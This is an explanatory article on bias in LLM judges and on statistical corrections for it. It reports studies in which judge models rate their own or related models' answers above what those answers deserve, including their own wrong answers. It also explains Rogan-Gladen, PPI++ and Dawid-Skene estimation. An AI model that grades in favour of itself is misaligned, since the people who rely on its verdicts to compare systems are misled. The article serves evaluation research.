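Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and summarisation tasks. Three trained people rated each of the 5,364 answers on six dimensions, and the mean of their ratings was the human score. The same nine models then judged all the answers.

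GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. But the models' scores were so close that Spiliopoulou and colleagues think a bias of this size is enough to affect a comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All the judgments date from November 2024, so the estimates are weak evidence about current models.

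Noise in the human scores may have inflated some of these estimates. The three raters gave identical scores 81 percent of the time, but most answers got high marks, and agreement beyond chance was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28). Noisy human scores flatten the regression line, because some answers with high scores got them by luck. The regression then gives too little weight to real differences in quality and attributes the rest of their effect to self-preference. In the worked example, if noise cut the slope from 1 to 0.5, the estimate would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

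This error tends to make judges that write good answers appear to favour their own, and judges that write poor answers appear to do the opposite. The results for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that pattern, though the positive estimate for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo fits it less well. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate the estimates. When they removed the two weakest models, the estimates shrank slightly but stayed significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Controlling for answer length changed almost nothing. Replacing the human scores with the average scores of LLM judges from other families also gave similar results, although this check would not detect any bias those families share with the human raters or with the judge.

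### Tasks with right answers

Verifiable tasks avoid the problem of biased human raters. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open-weight judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

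The analysis of bias covers pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When the strongest judges chose their own answers, they were usually right. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, was right about 97 percent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 percent of the time on MATH500 and 73 percent of the time on MMLU.

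The two MATH500 figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose the judge's model is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs, and the judge votes for its own model in 950 of those and in 34 of the other 40. Then 97 percent of its votes for its own model are correct, although it also votes for 85 percent of that model's wrong answers. Its model gets 984 wins instead of 960, an inflation of only 2.4 percentage points. Against an equally good rival, the same voting rates would give the judge's model about 92 percent of the wins instead of 50. Self-preference can therefore distort results most in close comparisons, which are also the ones for which people most need a judge.

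Making a judge vote for its own answers less often may also remove votes those answers deserved. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (*Breaking the Mirror*, 2025) altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it compared its news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. They used verdicts from three other LLMs as the reference for whether a vote was justified. One version of the intervention reversed 97 percent of the judge's unjustified votes for its own summaries, but also 87 percent of the justified ones.

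### A control for poor judging

Chen and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may also be bad at recognising the right solution, whoever wrote it. A judge that tossed a coin would choose its own wrong answers half the time without any favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with somebody else's:

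1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, according to an answer key, a test suite or a panel of neutral LLMs.
2. For each question, find a third model whose answer was also worse than that reference answer.
3. Ask the judge to compare each inferior answer with the reference answer, in both orders, and record the probability of a vote for the inferior one.
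4. Subtract the probability for the third model's answer from the probability for the judge's own, and average over the questions.

The result is how much more likely the judge is to vote for an inferior answer when the answer is its own. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 54.1 percent. The excess was 20.0 points, which implies about 34 percent for substitutes. On the instruction-following benchmark AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 49.8 percent, but its excess was −0.2 points, similar to that of a judge that votes at random.

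Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained, and about half the results lost statistical significance. MATH500 showed an average reduction of 98.76 percent, while MMLU kept a clear signal. Averaging their figures for the 11 judges shows where the two benchmarks differ:

| | MATH500 | MMLU |
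|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of a vote for the judge's own inferior answer | 39.4% | 49.1% |
| Mean excess over substitutes | 2.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Mean of the judges' percentage reductions | 99% | 93% |
| Judges with a significant excess | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Inferior answers per judge | 20 to 144 | 50 to 210 |

The 98.76 percent reduction is easy to misread. Some judges voted for substitutes more often than for themselves, so their reductions exceeded 100 percent and offset judges such as Qwen2.5-72B, whose excess was still large. The percentage also compares the excess with a raw rate that would be well above zero for any judge that makes mistakes. The excess in percentage points is more informative, and it is positive on both benchmarks. MATH500 provides less evidence about the best judges because they made few mistakes on it, with Qwen2.5-72B making 20.

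Chen and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first. With the new control, this did not help consistently. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's excess from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU but raised it from 9.4 to 18.9 on MATH500.

### What the control can wrongly remove

The control can subtract some of the bias it is supposed to isolate. A judge that wrongly identifies Sydney as the capital of Australia will prefer its own answer, "Sydney", to "Canberra". It will also prefer a substitute's "Sydney", so the measured excess preference for its own answer is zero. That is correct for testing whether the judge favours an answer because its own model wrote it. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the judge inflates its model's score should count the undeserved win, since a rival that makes different errors would not receive it.

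Roytburg and colleagues checked the effect of shared mistakes by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers consider the results for all the judges broadly consistent with the main analysis, but the results for these two models suggest that the estimate for a single judge depends a good deal on the choice of substitutes.

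The substitutes may also be better than the answers they replace. The matching requires only that both lose to the reference answer, so one may lose narrowly and the other badly. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, the substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the excess was about −18 points on one dataset and −23 on the other. GPT-4 may be biased against its own summaries, but it may equally have preferred the substitutes because they were better. Across all the experiments, the judges' win rates correlated at 0.85 with those of their substitutes, which is reassuring about the averages but not about any particular pairing.

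Neither this control nor Chen and colleagues' measure of harmful votes covers pairs where both answers are right. A judge could favour its own style in every such pair without affecting either result.

Studies of newer judges still disagree about whether they favour their own model's answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges' average scores for their own and for other models' output. The differences ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with GPT-5.5 at +0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 at +0.51. These are raw gaps, like the 0.9 in the worked example, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, all eight judges favoured their own model, including two Qwen models whose answers came last in the panel's combined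 ranking. The study reports that answer quality did not explain the effect. The two papers used different tasks and controls, and neither result establishes how a given judge will behave on another task.

### Judges related to the model they assess

A judge can also favour a model that resembles it. The resemblance may come from a shared model family, as with the Claude and GPT judges in *Play Favorites*, or from training data. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's output and may then use the stronger model as the judge. Researchers call the resulting bias preference leakage. Excluding a model from judging its own answers does not prevent this favouritism.

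Related models also complicate Roytburg and colleagues' control. If a judge favours its whole model family and the substitute comes from that family, the subtraction removes part of the favouritism from the estimate. Excluding substitutes from the same family changed their average excess by only about 0.3 percentage points. But the exclusion was by provider, so it would not remove another company's model that had learned from the judge's output.

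A crossed experiment can test whether judges favour models trained on their own text. Two copies of one model are trained, one on text from model A and the other on text from model B, and A and B then grade both of these students. Suppose A gives its own student 7.8 and B's student 7.2, while B gives A's student 7.3 and its own 7.5. A's student leads by 0.6 under A's grading and trails by 0.2 under B's. If both judges use the scale alike, the difference of 0.8 is the sum of their biases toward their own students. Each judge's general leniency cancels when one of its scores is subtracted from the other, and the students' difference in quality cancels when the two judges are compared. Finding how much each judge contributes to the 0.8 requires another reference, such as human ratings.

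The reason judges favour related models is less clear. One hypothesis is familiarity: a judge prefers text it would have been likely to write. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording how probable each answer is under the judge's own model and checking whether accounting for that probability changes the family effect. The study also cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so grouping models by family may miss some relevant relationships.

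The resemblance between a grader and the models it rates might extend across the whole industry. A possible sign of this comes from *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, where models answered questionnaires about themselves. Their answers on responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from three LLM judges but only 0.18 with human ratings. No judge rated models from its own provider, and the link with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length and formatting. One possible explanation is that developers train their models toward a similar picture of a good assistant, which shapes both how models describe themselves and how they judge others.

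The evidence for this is thin, and the study calls the finding suggestive. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.042 and appeared on only one of five traits. If there were no effect and the five tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value this low about 19 percent of the time. Averaged over the five traits, self-descriptions correlated weakly with both the LLM judges (0.13) and the human raters (0.09).

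### Why a panel keeps a shared bias

Where no human ratings exist, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families, which dilutes self-preference. If three judges from different developers each add 0.6 points to their own model's score, averaging the judges' scores adds 0.2 points to each of those three models. Comparisons among the three are then fair, but a fourth model with no judge on the panel is at a 0.2-point disadvantage. Barring judges from scoring their own model removes this disadvantage, although different judges then score different models, so differences in the judges' severity need correcting.

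Enlarging a panel of judges does not reduce a bias they all share, such as a preference for a certain style. Shared errors also make a panel less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. By the same formula, adding more similar judges could not raise this figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average. In about half of these 51 cases, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction".

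Choosing judges from different model families does not solve this. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much information as 3.51 independent judges, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed fully explained their shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that judges from different families did not make independent errors when they used the same prompt. Correlated errors can distort estimates of graders' accuracy that are based on their agreement with each other.

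Judges can share a bias even if the correlation between their errors is low. If every judge adds a constant to its scores for one system's answers, the correlations between their errors on those answers stay the same.

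## Correcting an average score with a human-labelled sample

Reference labels can reveal a bias that a whole panel of judges shares. Labelling every answer would make the judges unnecessary, so evaluators have people label only a calibration sample. A judge scores every answer, and the evaluators use the sample to correct the judge's average score. As with the essay scores, this does not correct the individual verdicts.

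### From the judged pass rate to the true accuracy

For pass/fail verdicts, the correction uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers that it passes) and specificity (the share of incorrect answers that it fails). Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.7, and a system gets 50 of 100 questions right. The judge passes 45 of the 50 correct answers and 15 of the 50 incorrect ones, so the system appears to score 60 percent. In general:

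judged pass rate = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the accuracy gives the correction:

accuracy = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

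The same judge underrates a system that is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 answers, it passes 81 of the 90 correct ones and 3 of the 10 incorrect ones, for a score of 84 percent. At an accuracy of 75 percent the two kinds of mistake cancel, because the judge wrongly fails 7.5 answers in 100 and wrongly passes another 7.5. It overrates systems below 75 percent and underrates those above, so the measured gap between the systems at 50 and 90 percent is 24 points instead of the real 40.

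The correction divides by the factor that gaps shrink by, here 0.6. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is right.

A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. Every system gets a pass rate of 100 percent whatever its true accuracy, so the accuracy cannot be identified from the pass rate, and the formula returns 0/0. A judge that tosses a coin also has a J of 0, so its pass rate cannot identify the accuracy either. A J close to 0 is also a problem. With a J of 0.1, the formula multiplies any error in the pass rate by ten.

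### The interval and the choice of labels

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration sample, and the uncertainty of those estimates carries over into the corrected accuracy. Lee and colleagues use this approximation for its variance:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + a² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the pass rate on n judged answers, a is the corrected accuracy, s₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ incorrect answers, and s₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct ones. With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind, the 95 percent interval for the system at 50 percent accuracy is about 40 to 60 percent. Judging a million more answers would only narrow it to about 41 to 59. The uncorrected score has a much narrower interval, 57 to 63 percent, but it excludes the true accuracy.

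Lee and colleagues simulated this judge at 21 levels of accuracy, 10,000 times each, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true accuracy except at a few levels. The corrected one contained it close to 95 percent of the time at every level. (For small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, so that a judge with no observed errors does not appear perfect.)

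The interval also depends on how the labels are divided between correct and incorrect answers. If most answers are correct, an error in the sensitivity affects most of the score, so it makes sense to spend more labels on sensitivity. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten labels of each kind, followed by this split:

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − s₀)/(1 − s₁)] × m₁

For the system with a judged score of 84 percent, this method assigns about 150 of 200 labels to correct answers and 50 to incorrect ones. If the number of judged answers is unlimited, the margin of error is 7.5 points, compared with 8.9 for an even split. But nobody knows which answers are correct until someone has labelled them, so the method is easiest to use with an existing pool of labelled answers or with answers built to be right or wrong.

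An evaluator with 200 labels could ignore the judge and average the labels. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the system's output, the margin of error for the system with 50 percent accuracy is 6.9 points, smaller than the corrected judge achieves with any number of judged answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854 for the correction to be more precise than the labels alone, even at an accuracy of 50 percent, where the judge helps most. When both are 0.9, the correction is more precise for accuracies between about 17 and 83 percent, which excludes many strong systems on easy benchmarks.

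On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval but not on Chatbot Arena. Even so, the correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate the win rates of six older models, repeatedly setting aside a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The average bias fell toward zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the human win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar strength.

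The formula extends to scales with more than two levels. For each score an answer can deserve, the evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each possible score, then inverts the resulting table. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided the ends of a six-level scale for conference papers. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that score to 312 on average, and the correction reduced this to about 265. The table for six levels has 30 free entries, so the evaluator needs many labels to cover rare scores or has to merge them with neighbouring ones.

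### Adding the average human-minus-judge difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a simpler route, which they developed for scientists who use machine-learning predictions in place of costly measurements. Applied to a judge, the estimate of a mean is:

estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human − judge) on the labelled answers

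Suppose the judge averages 0.60 on 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers that people have labelled, the judge averages 0.62 and the people average 0.51. The judge is 0.11 too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate is 0.60 − 0.11 = 0.49. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the judge's bias is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels. This holds however bad the judge is, and for scores from 0 to 100 as well as pass/fail verdicts. The offsets that Sunkavalli subtracted from essay scores work the same way.

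The two groups of answers are separate, so their variances add:

variance = variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of (human − judge) / n

With N = 10,000, the first term is tiny. The second depends on how often the judge disagrees with the humans, which cannot be calculated from the averages alone. Suppose that among the 200 labelled answers the judge wrongly passed 30 and wrongly failed 8, which accounts for the excess of 22 passes. The 95 percent margin of error is then 5.9 points, compared with 6.9 for the human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 274 human labels.

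A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the labels alone, because the variance of the difference can exceed that of the human scores. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge a weight w:

estimate = human mean + w × (judge's mean on unlabelled answers − judge's mean on labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The weight that minimises the variance is the covariance of the human and judge scores, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's scores and (1 + n/N). In the example, this weight is 0.64. The estimate becomes 0.51 + 0.64 × (0.60 − 0.62), or about 0.497, and is as precise as an average of about 330 human labels alone.

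These guarantees hold only if the judge is independent of the labelled sample. A developer who rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 labels will underestimate the difference between the judge and the human labels, and needs fresh labels to correct the score.

### What each correction assumes

Fiedler (2026) proves in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan-Gladen formula is the PPI++ formula with a weight of 1/J. In the example, J is about 0.615, so the weight is 1.62 and the estimate is 0.478.

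The weights differ because the methods make different assumptions about the gap between the judge's averages of 0.60 and 0.62. PPI++ assumes that both groups of answers came from the same population, so the gap of 0.02 must be due to chance and requires only a partial adjustment. Rogan-Gladen allows the two groups to differ in accuracy, so it treats the gap as a real difference that the judge's errors have shrunk, and scales it back up to 0.0325.

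Rogan-Gladen is therefore the safer choice when the share of correct answers has changed since people labelled the sample. For example, the labelled answers might be 75 percent correct and the new ones 50 percent correct. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would score the new answers at 60 percent. Its errors cancel on the labelled answers, so the average difference between its scores and the human labels is zero, and prediction-powered inference leaves the new score at 60 percent. Rogan-Gladen corrects it to the true 50 percent.

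Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which the accuracy of the calibration answers ranged from 25 to 75 percent and that of the new answers stayed at 50 percent. Of five estimators, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased. But the simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, as the formula requires, and in practice they may vary. If a new system's mistakes are more plausible than those in the calibration sample, the judge's specificity may fall. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt could also change the judge's behaviour, and they suggest estimating its error rates separately for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds a judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate, using constrained maximum likelihood, and includes a version for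 judges whose reliability varies between kinds of output.

PPI++ is a better choice than Rogan-Gladen when an evaluator can label a random sample of the answers being scored, because the evaluator then doesn't have to assume that the judge's error rates carry over from other data. The basic version of PPI++ needs a representative sample, though Angelopoulos and colleagues have extended their method to some cases where the labelled sample comes from a different population. Rogan-Gladen is useful mainly when the labels come from other data.

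### One calibration for several systems

A judge's sensitivity and specificity may vary with the system whose answers it grades. Estimating them once, on one system's answers, saves money on labels, but using those estimates to correct every other system's scores may introduce errors.

Suppose two systems are both 50 percent accurate. On the first, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so the pass rate is 60 percent and the correction returns 50. On the second, the judge has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.6. Out of 100 answers, it passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 20 of the 50 incorrect ones, a pass rate of 65 percent. Using the first system's calibration, the corrected score is (0.65 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 58.3 percent. The correction therefore widens the second system's false lead from 5 points to 8.3.

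Fiedler derives the size of this error:

error = [ accuracy × change in sensitivity − (1 − accuracy) × change in specificity ] / J

Each change is the new system's value minus the calibrated system's, and J is calculated for the calibrated system. Here the error is (0 + 0.5 × 0.1)/0.6, or 0.083. A poor judge with a J of 0.2 would triple that error.

Using the same calibration for two systems also can't correct their ranking. The difference between their corrected scores is the raw difference divided by J. This widens both the gap and the interval around it, but as long as J is positive, the same system stays ahead. If the raw scores put the wrong system ahead, its lead will be larger after the correction.

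Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one system was truly 5 points better and the judge had a J of 0.3 on the weaker one. The shared correction became more biased as the gap in J between the systems grew. At a gap of 0.3, it was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true value less often. Calibrating each system separately removed much of Rogan-Gladen's bias but left its intervals wide. PPI++, which always used labels from the system it was correcting, kept its coverage close to 95 percent.

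### A test on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler also compared the methods on real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each system's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma a challenger whose answers nobody had labelled yet.

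These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
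| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, Gemma was the better system, but applying the same correction to both systems put it 33 points behind Qwen. Mistral Large, the grader, passed 99 percent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 percent of Gemma's, and it was poor at catching either system's mistakes. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Its verdicts on Gemma carried so little information that even a separate Rogan-Gladen calibration gave an interval too wide to be useful.

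PPI++ identified the right winner in biology but overstated the winner's lead by about 10 points, and neither of its intervals contained the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when a judge is this weak, so one possible explanation is that the calibration questions happened to suit Gemma. The results come from a single split of the questions, so they cannot show whether this explanation is right.

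Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's J for each system, and the difference in J between systems, before trusting a shared calibration. In biology, the interval for the difference was well away from zero, which was a clear warning. In mathematics, the interval included zero for both judges, yet the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen. Fiedler warns that passing this check does not make a shared calibration safe.

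The formula for the error shows one reason. Suppose a judge is more lenient toward one system, with a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.65 instead of 0.70. J is 0.6 in both cases, but the shared correction overrates that system by 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 percentage points, whatever the system's true accuracy. A judge that favours its own model's outputs could easily show this pattern.

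Something similar happened with Mistral Large on the engineering questions. It passed 71 percent of Gemma's correct answers and 65 percent of Qwen's, but caught 64 percent of Gemma's mistakes compared with 80 percent of Qwen's. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. The difference in J was not clearly distinguishable from zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J. This requires some human labels from every system, so sharing a correction saves less labelling.

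A judge can estimate the gap between two systems correctly and still be wrong about the accuracy of each. On the law questions, Mistral Large's raw scores put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But it scored both systems at around 70 percent when their true accuracies were 33 and 31 percent. The gap was nearly right because the two overestimates happened to be almost the same size.

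### Learning from several labelled systems

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project page from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a study in which researchers calibrated on several systems at once. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96 and 25 percent would have a J of 0.21.

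The correction uses a regression to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity from systems whose feedback people have labelled. It then uses the pass rates from many judges to estimate the accuracy of a system without labels. With five labelled systems, which took about 200 hours of human work, the largest error in a system's estimated accuracy was 1.2 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for majority voting among the 14 judges. Rejecting feedback if at least four judges objected reduced the largest voting error to 2.8 percent, but the regression beat every voting rule even with one labelled system.

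These are good results for such lenient judges, but they rest on few test cases. People labelled the output of only six of the 14 systems, so each test calibrates on five and checks the result on the sixth. Like any shared calibration, the method also assumes that the judges' error rates carry over to the new system. An evaluator with several labelled systems can at least check how much those rates vary. All the systems here did the same narrow task, and the rates may vary more on open-ended questions.

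### How many labels a judge can save

A better formula cannot extract much from a judge whose verdicts correlate weakly with the reference labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass/fail scores, no unbiased estimate has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. Even with unlimited judged answers, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

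1/(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels. In the example with 200 labels, r² is about 0.40 and the factor is 1.67, so the judge could never make them worth more than about 334.

They then prove that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the assessed system is correct. Under those conditions, using the judge helps no more than doubling the number of labels would.

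An automated judge can save only a limited number of human labels when it makes at least as many mistakes as the system it is checking. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge fails 50 of the good answers and passes 50 of the bad ones. The judge agrees with the human labels 90 percent of the time, but half of the 100 answers it fails are right. Combining its verdicts with 200 human labels gives an estimate as precise as 250 human labels would give alone, a factor of 1.25. If all 100 of the judge's mistakes were good answers that it failed, the factor would be 1.8. A judge that passed every answer would also agree 90 percent of the time, but it would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

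In experiments on MMLU, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading judges of the time assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using the probabilities it assigned to each answer instead of its single choice raised the factor a little. The factor then slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 percent less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

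The MT-Bench result does not follow from the factor-of-two proof. In pairwise comparison, the system's score is its win rate, which is 50 percent for an average system. A judge can easily agree with human experts more than half the time, in which case the proof's condition fails. The general limit of 1/(1 − r²) still applies, and it happened to stay below two in these data.

The proof also assumes that evaluators choose the labelled answers at random and that the estimate uses only the scores, not the content of the questions. Sampling separately within groups of similar questions might do better, although Dorner and colleagues rarely found that adding a judge more than doubled the value of human labels sampled in the same way. A judge can replace more human labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises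 from two to four. The same mathematics applies to human graders. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the system they assess, thousands of their labels can at most double the value of a small expert sample.

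## Estimating rater error without an answer key

The corrections in the previous section all require human labels. An evaluator who has none can still count how often the graders agree with each other and, under one strong assumption, use those counts to work out how accurate each grader is.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when the true values are unknown. Their model assigns every item a hidden true class, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and every grader a table with the probability of each verdict for each true class. For pass/fail verdicts, the table amounts to the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The model makes the strong assumption that graders err independently given the true class, so if one grader wrongly passes an incorrect answer, another is no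 more likely to do so.

Like the Rasch model, the method uses joint estimation, in this case of the hidden classes and the error tables. But a Rasch severity measures a rater relative to other raters, whereas the error tables are supposed to measure a grader relative to the truth.

### Accuracy from agreement

Suppose half the answers are correct, and graders A, B and C are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of answers.

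The pattern is easier to see after doubling each rate and subtracting 1, which gives a scale from −1 to 1 where a coin toss scores 0. The accuracies of A, B and C become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the agreement of A and B becomes 0.48, which is 0.8 × 0.6. The scaled agreement of any two independent graders is the product of their scaled accuracies, so it is 0.32 for A and C and 0.24 for B and C.

An evaluator who sees only the three agreements can work backwards. Multiplying A's two agreements and dividing by the third cancels B and C and leaves the square of A's scaled accuracy:

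0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, or 90 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Three graders who were wrong 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time would agree with each other as often as three who were right at those rates. The full model has the same ambiguity, because swapping the names of the classes leaves the data unchanged. If 70 percent of answers are correct and a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, it passes 69 percent of them. It would also pass 69 percent if 30 percent were correct and it had a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.1. Collecting more verdicts cannot show which version is true, so analysts usually assume that graders do better than chance, meaning that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

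### The algorithm

With unequal classes, lopsided errors or many graders, the square-root formula no longer suffices. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the graders. Implementations such as Toloka's *DawidSkene*, part of a software library for combining crowdworkers' labels, follow the same cycle:

1. Guess the class of each answer, for instance by majority vote.
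2. Use these guesses as the answer key to compute the class frequencies and each grader's error table. This is the M-step.
3. Recompute the probability that each answer is correct. For each class, multiply its frequency by the probability that the graders would give the verdicts they gave, then divide by the total over all classes. This is the E-step.
4. Return to step 2, counting an answer that is 70 percent likely to be correct as 0.7 of a correct answer and 0.3 of an incorrect one. Stop when the estimates settle.

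In the example, all three graders agree on 510 of 1,000 answers. A disagrees with the other two on 110, B on 150 and C on 230. Taking the majority as the truth gives estimated accuracies of 89, 85 and 77 percent. B and C look better than they are because their own votes helped to form the majority. The first E-step lowers the confidence in those majorities, and where A disagrees with the other two, they are now only 70 percent likely to be right. The estimates fall to 88, 82 and 72 percent, and after four rounds they are 88.4, 81.2 and 70.4. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and from there the estimates move gradually towards 90, 80 and 70.

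Under the final estimates, when two raters disagree with A, the majority is right only 51 percent of the time, so their two votes together count for barely more than A's one.

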